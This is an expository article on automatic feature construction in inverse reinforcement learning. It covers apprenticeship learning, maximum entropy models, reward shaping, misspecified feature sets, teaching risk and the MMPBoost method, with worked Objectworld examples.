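# Automatic feature construction in inverse reinforcement learning

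## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of an agent's behaviour to work out what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the algorithm starts with behaviour, usually a person's, and returns a reward function that accounts for it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot, and the prediction of taxi routes.

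The main reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that rewards are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could write down the right weights for these factors. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.

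Abbeel and Ng could list the quantities that matter, which are called the features of the reward. In most early work, a person chose these features. Automatic feature construction is the attempt to have an algorithm choose them.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states s, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
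- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a reward function r(s). Some papers let the reward depend on the action or the next state as well.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test problems, for example, the states are the cells of a 128 by 128 grid. The agent tries to move in one of the four compass directions, but 30% of attempts fail and produce a random move. A few regions of the grid have positive reward.

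A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows π from a starting state s₀ visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and its discounted return is r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + … In the grid, γ is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 0.37. The value of a policy is its expected return over the random transitions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

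### The inverse problem

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The learner knows the whole process except the reward r, including the transition probabilities, which some later methods do not assume are known. In the easier versions of the problem it also has the expert's complete policy, but in the realistic version it has only demonstrations, a finite set of paths that the expert took. The learner must return a reward that explains the expert's behaviour.

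An obvious alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the expert's actions. Abbeel and Ng point out that copying a recorded path fails in highway driving because the traffic is different each time. Arora and Doshi add that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still describes the task. A learner with the reward can plan again. This advantage holds only if the learned reward is correct in the new situation, which depends partly on its features.

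### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A reward feature is a function φᵢ(s) that turns a state into a number. With k features, the usual assumption is that the reward is their weighted sum:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w·φ(s)

The person supplies the features φ, and the algorithm looks for the weights w. Abbeel and Ng divided their grid into 64 square blocks and defined one feature per block, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 outside it. The weight on a feature is the reward for standing in its block.

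Linearity makes the value of a policy easy to write. Because the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the sum:

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]

= w · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations of the policy π, which are the expected discounted sums of each of the k features along the paths that π produces. In the grid, each entry is the expected discounted time that the agent spends in one block. If the reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under every choice of weights.

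Abbeel and Ng used this fact to avoid the need for the true reward altogether. They called the task apprenticeship learning: find a policy that does as well as the expert by the expert's own, unknown standard. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, which the learner estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. If a policy π has feature expectations within distance ε of μ_E, then for any weight vector of length at most 1,

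|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The true weights are among the vectors that this inequality covers, so the learner loses at most ε without knowing which vector they are.

The algorithm finds such a policy by starting with an arbitrary one and repeating two steps. First, it computes the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. Then it solves the decision process with those weights as the reward and adds the resulting policy to the collection. It stops when the widest margin is at most ε, at which point some random mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of μ_E. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds required grows only a little faster than k.

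The guarantee covers only performance, so the weights that the algorithm computes along the way need not resemble the expert's. It also assumes that the given features can express the true reward, at least approximately. With k features, the proof requires 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations for the algorithm to succeed with probability 1 − δ, so a designer who adds features as a precaution may need more data.

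### The maximum entropy model

Many different policies can share the same feature expectations, and an imperfect expert may match no single optimal policy at all. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics: among all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further preference between paths. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form. Write ζ for a path and f(ζ) for the sum of the features along it. Then

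P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many papers write the exponent as β times the total reward, where the inverse temperature β describes how noisy the demonstrator is: at β = 0 all paths are equally likely, and as β grows the best paths take nearly all the probability.

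Every possible path has some probability under this model, so a demonstrator's mistake does not rule out a reward; it only makes that reward less likely. The learner can therefore fit the weights by maximum likelihood. With m demonstrations whose average feature count is f̃, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(ζᵢ | w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w)

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | w) f(ζ)

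The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's expected counts under the current weights. If taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the counts match and Abbeel and Ng's performance argument applies again.

The expected count takes the most computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the paths. A backward pass, much like ordinary planning, computes the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each state under the model. Each step of the fit therefore includes something close to solving the whole decision process, as it does in every method built on this likelihood.

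Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states (road segments), and the reward was linear in 22 features, which counted things like miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method and 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route. The comparison among learning methods kept the 22 features fixed, so it could not show whether the drivers cared about something those features left out.

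The path formula needs care when actions have uncertain outcomes. A tempting fix is to multiply it by the transition probabilities, but Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the resulting model favours risky actions: a large enough reward at the end of a path can outweigh a small chance of getting there. The remedy, also due to Ziebart, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It gives a policy through a softened form of the usual planning equations:

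Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q is the value of taking an action now and behaving sensibly afterwards, and V is a smooth maximum of Q over actions. A lot of later work called "maximum entropy" uses this policy.

Gleave and Toyer also show that the likelihood does not require a linear reward. For a reward with arbitrary parameters θ, the gradient has the same form, except that the derivative of the reward with respect to θ replaces the features. The original justification, matching feature counts, no longer applies, but they report that the procedure still works well in practice. Most attempts to learn features along with the reward depend on this generalisation to nonlinear rewards.

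### Rewards with the same optimal behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine the reward. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a central difficulty. In the extreme case, the reward is the same in every state, such as zero everywhere. If the process never ends, every policy then earns the same return, so every policy is optimal and any demonstration is consistent with the reward.

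Other changes are harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies as it was. (Under the maximum entropy model the multiplication does alter the predicted noise, exactly as a change in β would.) A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, analysed. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and add to the reward for each transition the discounted change in potential:

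r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the +γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next after discounting. In the long run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions. The values of all policies therefore shift by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay optimal.

It is easy to design a reward that lacks this cancellation. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the bonus on each lap. With a potential that rises towards the goal, the agent would have lost the bonus as it rode away again. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that,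 without further assumptions about the decision process, scaling and potential shaping are the only changes to the reward that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

It does not matter if a learner returns the true reward multiplied by 2 or shaped by some potential. The problem, as Gleave and Toyer note, is rewards that agree with the demonstrations but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, often in states the expert never visited. The formal results on the size of this set of rewards become important once the reward model is flexible.

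### Measuring a learned reward

Because of these equivalences, the difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. Arora and Doshi also find fault with comparing the resulting policies action by action, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task but barely change the score. They recommend comparing how much reward the policies obtain.

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, call such a measure the expected value difference. Let r̂ be the learned reward, π̂ the policy that is optimal for it, and π* the policy that is optimal for the true reward r*. The score is

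E[Σₜ γᵗ r*(sₜ) | π*] − E[Σₜ γᵗ r*(sₜ) | π̂]

Both terms use the true reward, r*. A score of zero means that following the learned reward loses no true reward, and larger scores are worse. The score is in the units of r*, so scores from different test problems are not comparable. Computing it also requires knowing r*, so it is mostly limited to simulations whose designers wrote the reward themselves.

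A low expected value difference in the training environment is only weak evidence that the learned reward is correct, so the same authors added a transfer test. They placed each learned reward in four new randomly generated environments of the same kind, computed the optimal policy in each and measured the expected value difference again.

A reward can work in training but fail on transfer because it depends on the wrong features. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup without passing over a laptop, and the laptop is at the left end of the table in every demonstration. A reward that penalises closeness to the laptop and one that penalises the left end of the table prescribe the same movements, and both have an expected value difference of zero. If somebody moves the laptop to the right, the second reward makes the arm carry the cup over it. More demonstrations with the laptop on the left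 would not have prevented this, because both rewards fit them equally well.

The test also requires a reward that is defined in the new environment. A table that lists a reward for each cell of one grid has no meaning on a grid with a different layout, but a reward written in terms of distances to objects can be used wherever those distances exist. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) state that their constructed features transfer the reward to any new environment where the component features, the simple ones that a person supplies at the start, are well defined.

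## How the choice of features limits the rewards that can be learned

In the laptop example, one reward used the distance to the laptop and the other used the position on the table. A learner can return the first reward only if it is given that distance or something from which it can compute it. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can return. The features and the ways the learner may combine them determine this set before the learner sees any demonstrations.

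### The argument

A short argument explains why more demonstrations cannot make up for missing features:

1. The learner returns a reward of the form r(s) = g(φ(s)), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and g is the function that the learner fits.
2. If two states have the same feature values, g gives them the same reward.
3. The true reward differs between two states that have the same feature values.
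4. The true reward therefore lies outside the hypothesis space.
5. No reward inside the hypothesis space leads to the same behaviour as the true one.
6. The learner therefore returns a reward that leads to the wrong behaviour, however many demonstrations it has.

Steps 1 and 2 hold for any g. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the chosen features limit the learnable rewards whether g is a linear combination or a neural network. A large enough network can approximate almost any function of its inputs, but it gives the same output for any two states whose inputs are identical. Steps 3 and 5 are claims about a particular task, and either can be false.

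If g is linear, the true reward can lie outside the hypothesis space even when step 3 is false. A reward can be written as a vector with one entry per state, and so can each feature. The learner can represent only weighted sums of the feature vectors, which make up their span. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 cells and 64 features, each indicating one block of cells, so the learnable rewards form a 64-dimensional subspace of a 16,384-dimensional space. A nonlinear g would not add any rewards in this grid, because each cell belongs to exactly one block and any function of the block indicators is therefore a weighted sum of them.

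A linear g limits the rewards that can be learned when features overlap. Ten yes-or-no features can distinguish 1,024 kinds of state. An unrestricted g can give each kind its own reward, but a linear g has only ten weights, plus a constant if one is included. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) describes the usual choices of g as a trade-off of this kind. Linear rewards are adequate for some tasks but fail when no weighted sum of the features is close to the true reward.

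### Objectworld

The Objectworld benchmark, which Levine and colleagues introduced with their Gaussian process method, clearly shows the limits of rewards that are linear in the features. It is an N by N grid, often 32 by 32, with coloured objects in random cells. The agent can step in four directions or stay still, and 30% of actions produce a random move instead. Each object has an inner and an outer colour from a set of C colours. For each inner and each outer colour, the learner receives either the distance to the nearest object of that colour or yes-or-no indicators for whether that distance is below 1, below 2 and so on up to N.

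Only two outer colours affect the reward, so the learner has to ignore the features for the other outer colours and all the inner colours. There are 128 indicators with 2 colours and 768 with 12. The transfer environments have the same N and C but different object placements.

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which each object has a single colour, and they gave the exact rewards. A cell is worth +1 if it is less than 3 cells from colour 1 and less than 2 cells from colour 2. It is worth −2 if it is that close to colour 1 but not to colour 2, and 0 otherwise. Let x₁ be 1 when the cell is near colour 1 in this sense and 0 when it is not, and define x₂ in the same way for colour 2. There are four cases:

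| Cell | x₁ | x₂ | True reward | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| near colour 1 only | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1.25 |
| near colour 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| near both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppose that a linear reward b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ matched the true values. The first row gives b = 0, the second gives w₁ = −2 and the third gives w₂ = 0. The reward near both colours would then be −2, but it is +1. If the learner also has the conjunction x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both indicators are 1, the gap closes:

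r = −2x₁ + 0·x₂ + 3x₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are component features and x₁x₂ is a composite feature. The learner had all the information it needed in x₁ and x₂, but it could not combine them into x₁x₂.

The last column of the table shows −0.75 − 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, the linear function with the smallest squared error against the true values when all four cases count equally. It ranks cells near only colour 2 above the cells where the true reward is 1. An agent that followed it would settle beside an isolated colour 2 object and earn 0 per step instead of 1.

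The least-squares fit is only an illustration. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm never receives the true reward values, and it depends mostly on the states that the expert visits or could easily have visited, so its weights would differ from the least-squares weights. But no weights can rank the states correctly. The weight w₁ must be positive for "near both" to have a higher reward than "near colour 2 only", and negative for "near neither" to have a higher reward than "near colour 1 only".

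The other distance thresholds do not help either. A weighted sum of indicators for colour 1 is still a function of the distance to colour 1 alone, and the same is true of colour 2. For any sum of two such functions, the difference

D = r(near both) − r(near 1 only) − r(near 2 only) + r(near neither)

is zero when the four cells share the same two distances to each colour. For the true reward it is 1 + 2 − 0 + 0 = 3.

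Missing information causes a different failure. If the learner has every distance to colour 1 but none to colour 2, it has to give the same value to all cells at the same distance from colour 1, even though some can be worth +1 and others −2. If a fraction p of the cells near colour 1 are also near colour 2, the average reward of a cell near colour 1 is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only when p exceeds two thirds. Below that, a learner that used the average would lead the agent to avoid colour 1, and therefore every cell with a positive reward. A conjunction or a neural network would not help, because its only input would be the distance to colour 1.

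### Could an equivalent reward do the same job?

One objection to step 5 of the argument is that a learner does not need the true reward itself, since a rescaled or shaped version leads to the same optimal behaviour. The hypothesis space may exclude the true reward but contain an equivalent one, and it is misspecified only if it contains neither.

For a noisy expert, one can check this exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed starting states and transitions, two rewards give the same maximum entropy behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping or in situations that occur with probability zero. Counting dimensions suggests that shaping can rarely make up for a poor set of features. With n states and m actions, a table of rewards r(s, a) has nm entries. The potential has n free values and the features have k weights, so every reward that shaping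 can bring into the span of the features lies in a subspace of at most n + k dimensions. In a 32 by 32 grid with five actions, that is at most 1,024 + k of 5,120 dimensions.

In Objectworld, shaping helps even less. The reward depends only on the cell, so the shaping term γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) would have to be the same for all five actions. Each action has a different most likely destination, so Φ must be equal in neighbouring cells and therefore across the whole grid. Shaping can therefore only add a constant to the reward. Adding a constant leaves D unchanged, and positive rescaling only multiplies it, so D never becomes zero. No linear reward in these features is therefore equivalent to the true one up to shaping and positive rescaling.

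The objection has more force when all that matters is the optimal policy in one environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that rewards with the same optimal policy can be far apart in the paper's distance measure, whereas rewards that give the same policy under the standard noisy models are at distance zero. A linear reward can therefore succeed by luck. In an Objectworld grid where every colour 2 object has a colour 1 object in the next cell, any cell near colour 2 is also near colour 1, so the third row of the table never occurs and the linear reward −2x₁ + 3x₂ equals the true reward in every cell. In a new grid with an isolated colour 2 object, the same formula gives the cells around it a reward of 3, the highest on the grid, when their true reward is 0.

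A transfer test is meant to catch this sort of error. Ordinary potential shaping does not have this weakness, because it preserves the ranking of policies even under different dynamics (*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, 2022).

Misspecified features can also do little harm. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) simulated a building with eight temperature zones. One agent, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow, while another, the follower, runs the heating and cooling for a reward that the leader has to infer from the follower's behaviour. In one test, the true reward contained products of different zones' temperatures, but the leader's features included only the square of each temperature. The leader's return stayed between −128.40 and −129.45, about the same as its return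 of −129.59 in the standard version of the task, where the follower's reward had no such products.

That result comes from three random seeds per condition and concerns the leader's own objective. It does not show that the inferred reward would serve the follower well in a different building. Kusaka and colleagues write that in continuous problems the recovered reward is "only as good as the chosen basis". Whether a missing feature matters depends on how the reward is later used.

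### Worldview mismatch and teaching risk

For linear rewards, we can calculate how much a missing feature could reduce the learner's performance. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) consider a teacher who knows the true features and a learner who has different ones, which they call a worldview mismatch. For example, a human driver may think in terms of pedestrians and lanes, while a car has only cameras and distance sensors.

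Let the true reward be w*·φ(s), with k features and a weight vector of length 1. Instead of φ(s), the learner receives Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that describes its worldview. In the simplest case, A picks out some of the features and drops the rest. The vectors v with Av = 0 form the kernel of A. If two policies' feature expectations differ by such a vector, the learner cannot tell the policies apart. The teaching risk is the largest amount of true reward per unit of length in any of these invisible directions:

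ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

It equals the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel, so it runs from 0 to 1.

In an example with two features, the true weights are w* = (0.6, 0.8) and the learner receives only the first feature, so A = (1 0). The kernel of A consists of the multiples of (0, 1), and the teaching risk is 0.8. The teacher's policy has feature expectations (5, 4), and the learner finds a policy with (5, 1), which matches the teacher's exactly on the feature the learner receives. The true values of the two policies are 0.6·5 + 0.8·4 = 6.2 and 0.6·5 + 0.8·1 = 3.8, so the learner loses 2.4, which equals the teaching risk of 0.8 times the distance of 3 between the two feature expectation vectors.

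A single well-chosen feature can contain most of the information that matters for the reward, so the number of features alone does not determine the risk. If the learner received only the sum of the two features, A would be (1 1), the invisible direction would be (−1, 1)/√2, and the risk would be 0.2/√2, or about 0.14.

Haug and colleagues prove a bound for a learner whose match is imperfect. If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the teacher's, as measured in its own worldview, then

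|w*·μ(π_T) − w*·μ(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*)·diam

Here π_T and π_L are the two policies, diam is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector orthogonal to its kernel. If A is the identity matrix, this reduces to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. More demonstrations and better optimisation reduce ε but do not change the second term.

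Optimal demonstrations can expose such a learner to a worse outcome than mediocre ones. Haug and colleagues give the example of a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, in which the agent must step left or right at every turn. The learner has a single feature, an indicator for the middle cell. That cell's weight in w* is 0, so all of w* lies in the kernel and the risk takes its maximum value of 1. The optimal policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average of 0.75 per step. The learner can't distinguish this policy from its mirror image, which alternates between the first two cells and earns −0.75. If the teacher instead demonstrates a policy that alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the two possible results are 0.25 and −0.25.

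They also show that whenever the risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, so an expert's flawless demonstration would look like a mistake. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, that set has flat faces and corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many different weights. So a small risk need not make the expert look wrong in practice.

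### Teaching features greedily

Since demonstrations cannot remove the risk, Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features. This could mean installing another sensor on a robot or pointing out a quantity that a human learner had overlooked. Each added feature appends a row to A. If the teacher could add any feature, adding w* itself would bring the risk to zero, but that amounts to telling the learner the reward. The teacher therefore has to choose from a fixed list of teachable features.

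The TRGREEDY algorithm repeats three steps. The teacher computes the teaching risk that would remain after adding each feature on the list, then adds the feature that would leave the lowest risk. Finally, the learner trains a policy to match the teacher's feature expectations in its new worldview. The experiments used a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for this last step.

The experiments used grids like Abbeel and Ng's, with one indicator feature per block of cells. In a 20 by 20 grid with 100 blocks, Haug and colleagues drew five random worldviews of every size from 1 to 100 features and trained a learner with each one. Performance varied less as the risk fell, as the bound suggests. Many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound is pessimistic. This was most common when the discount factor was close to 1, because an agent that barely discounts future rewards loses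 little by walking a long way to a rewarding block in its worldview.

In a smaller grid with a few valuable blocks and a few harmful ones, TRGREEDY usually started with the indicator for one of those blocks. Haug and colleagues then compared it with two alternatives over 100 random grids, with 70 teachable features in each:

- RANDOM, which adds features at random, did clearly worse.
- PERFGREEDY, which simulates the learner's training for every remaining feature and adds the one that gives the best performance, did slightly better. It was also far slower, and it requires the teacher to know which learning algorithm the learner uses.

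TRGREEDY requires that the teacher know both w* and A, and that the reward be linear in the teacher's features. A designer who does not know what the person wants cannot compute the teaching risk, so it is more useful for explaining how a missing feature harms learning than for detecting one.

### Why uncertainty over the weights does not help

A cautious designer might hope to deal with the problem by having the learner keep track of its own uncertainty. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does this. It starts with a prior probability for each weight vector w and updates it on the demonstrations:

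P(w | demonstrations) = P(demonstrations | w) P(w) / Σ_w′ P(demonstrations | w′) P(w′)

The sum over the hypothesis space makes the probabilities of the available hypotheses add up to 1, so the result measures how well each hypothesis does relative to the others. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, argue that such methods try to identify the correct hypothesis but should also test whether any of them is correct.

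In their example, a robot arm carries cups. The user wants the cups close to the table and keeps pushing the arm down, but the robot has no feature for the distance to the table. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses that it considers equally likely: the user wants the arm away from the laptop, or away from the user. Neither explains a downward push. Suppose the first gives each push a probability of 0.002 and the second 0.001. After one push, the robot's confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 67%. After ten, if it treats the pushes as independent evidence, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1 and it is 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. The tiny probabilities were evidence against both hypotheses, but the robot lost that evidence when it divided them by their sum to calculate its confidence.

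Averaging over the hypotheses does not remove this limit. The average of several linear rewards is the linear reward with the average weights, so it stays in the span of the features. If every hypothesis gives the same reward to two states with identical features, so does the average. A wide prior can make the robot hesitate for longer, but it puts no probability on a reward outside the hypothesis space.

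The probabilities that the division discards can serve as a warning that something is missing, and Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues build a detector on this idea. They also point out its limit. The richer the hypothesis space, the more likely it is that some wrong hypothesis explains the person's input fairly well, so that the robot mistakes a missing feature for a little noise. (Features are also only one of the things a designer can get wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that a robot with false assumptions about which options the person had can come to believe the opposite of the truth.)

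### A hypothesis space that is too large

A designer can rule out misspecification in a finite grid by giving every cell its own indicator feature, because every reward that depends only on the cell is then a weighted sum of the features. But the demonstrations provide far too little data to determine all the weights. A 32 by 32 Objectworld has 1,024 cells. Levine and colleagues used paths of 8 steps, so 32 demonstrations visit at most 256 different cells and leave at least 768 unvisited. The lack of visits is some evidence that those cells are not very valuable, but a reward of 0 and a reward of −2 may explain it equally well. The learner also cannot apply what it learns about one cell to another, whereas a single weight on "near colour 1" applies to every cell near that colour.

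Neural networks that learn rewards from raw states have a milder form of the same problem. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that a robot shown one demonstration of carrying the cup around the laptop could equally well conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved movements. Ruling out such alternatives takes a large and varied set of demonstrations, which people have to supply by hand.

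A small hypothesis space can remove this ambiguity altogether. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 states. The true reward is a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's output, its existing capital and the cost of new investment. When the reward is restricted to these features, the experts' behaviour determines it exactly. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general condition for removing the ambiguity in this way. In a problem without extra constraints on the agent, it requires that zero is the only pure shaping term in the span of the features, so two different rewards in the span can never be shaped versions of each other.

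Skalse and Abate prove that restricting the set of possible rewards can reduce ambiguity and can never increase it, assuming the restricted set still contains the true reward. Without that assumption, low ambiguity is little reason to trust the learned reward, since a set containing only one reward has no ambiguity but that reward is almost certainly wrong.

Including a few unnecessary features may do little harm. When Kusaka and colleagues gave their learner two features that the true reward did not use, the leader's return fell only from −129.59 to −131.84, and with five such features it was −130.92. Choosing among thousands of candidates is harder. Choi and Kim ask a person for every component feature that might be relevant, and their algorithm combines these into composite features. With two colours on a 32 by 32 grid, there are 64 component features. A conjunction can include each one,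 include its negation or leave it out, which gives 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, possible formulas. Many are redundant, but there are still far too many to try one by one, so the algorithm needs a way to decide which combinations to consider and when to stop adding them.

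## Building features step by step with boosting and regression trees

Two early methods avoid searching through every combination by working in rounds. In each round, the algorithm fits a reward, finds where the current features are inadequate, and builds new ones to fix this.

Both methods build features with decision trees. A decision tree applies tests to a state, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds a class label or, in a regression tree, a number. Each leaf corresponds to a conjunction of test results. In Objectworld, a tree that tests "near colour 1" and then "near colour 2" has a leaf for the cells near both. That leaf represents the composite feature x₁x₂, which the linear learner lacked.

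### Maximum margin planning

The first method, MMPBoost, extends an algorithm for robot navigation. A mobile robot's perception system computes features of the terrain, such as slope and vegetation. A formula turns these features into costs, and the robot's planner then finds the lowest-cost path. Engineers usually write this formula by hand, but Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned it from example paths.

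A cost is a negative reward. As before, f(ζ) is the sum of the features along a path ζ, so w·f(ζ) is now the path's total cost. Let ζ_E be the expert's path and L(ζ) the number of states on ζ that the expert's path avoids. The learner looks for weights such that, for every path ζ,

w·f(ζ_E) ≤ w·f(ζ) − L(ζ)

A path that strays from the expert's in one cell has to cost at least 1 more than the expert's, and a path that strays in 50 cells has to cost at least 50 more. Usually no weights meet all of these conditions, so the learner minimises the worst violation plus a penalty on large weights:

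R(w) = w·f(ζ_E) − min_ζ [w·f(ζ) − L(ζ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

With several demonstrations, it averages the violations. To compute the minimum, the learner lowers the cost of every state off the expert's path by 1 and runs the planner on the altered map. The discount makes mistakes cheaper, so the planner returns the path ζ* that most threatens the expert's. The weights then move against the subgradient, a generalised gradient for functions with corners:

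f(ζ_E) − f(ζ*) + λw

Each step increases the penalty on features that are more common on the planner's path and reduces it on those more common on the expert's path. The maximum entropy gradient makes a similar comparison but averages over all paths. Here the planner's path is enough, so each step needs only one run of a fast planner, such as the shortest-path algorithm A*.

Ratliff and colleagues showed that the same features could produce different behaviour. When the example paths stayed on the road, the planner stayed on the road in a new part of the map. When the example paths seemed chosen to keep the traveller hidden, the planner took different routes.

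### MMPBoost

The cost in maximum margin planning is still linear in the features. Suppose roads are mid-grey in an aerial photograph, while woods are darker and fields are lighter. A linear function of brightness is lowest at one end of the scale, so it cannot give roads the lowest cost, but a regression tree can do so by using two brightness tests to separate mid-grey from darker and lighter terrain.

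Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, construct such trees automatically. They borrow from boosting, a technique that improves a predictor by adding simple models one at a time, each aimed at the errors that remain. Each round of MMPBoost has five steps:

1. Fit the weights on the current features by maximum margin planning, and compute the altered cost map.
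2. Run the planner on this map to get the path ζ*.
3. Collect the base features (the component features, in this case) of every state on both paths. Label the states on ζ* with +1 and the states on the expert's path with −1.
4. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict the label from the base features.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map and add its output as a new feature.

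The labels come from the same gradient idea. If every cell had its own adjustable cost, a gradient step would raise the cost of cells on ζ* and lower the cost of cells on the expert's path. That would correct the path on one map but leave the map's other cells unchanged. The classifier extends the correction to other cells with similar base features. In the photograph example, the planner might cut through woods while the expert follows the road. The classifier would then learn to label dark cells positive and mid-grey cells negative, and the next fit could put a positive cost on its output.

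In the first test, Ratliff and colleagues gave the learner the greyscale aerial photograph, five blurred copies of it, a constant, and paths that people had drawn. Each new feature was a regression tree with 10 leaves. On an unseen region, the linear method produced an almost uniform cost map and planned nearly straight lines. MMPBoost matched the human paths well, and its first new feature was largely a road detector. MMPBoost also outperformed a linear learner that had extra features designed by hand for this kind of image.

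In the second test, an operator drove a large robot over several kilometres of rough ground. Ratliff and colleagues cut the record into 301 short examples, each covering the 10 metres around the robot. The base features included the slope of the ground and the density of laser returns at different heights. The robot's existing cost function had taken weeks of tuning in the field, and MMPBoost started with the feature maps that engineers had built for that function. After a few rounds, MMPBoost's paths had a lower average loss than the existing system's.

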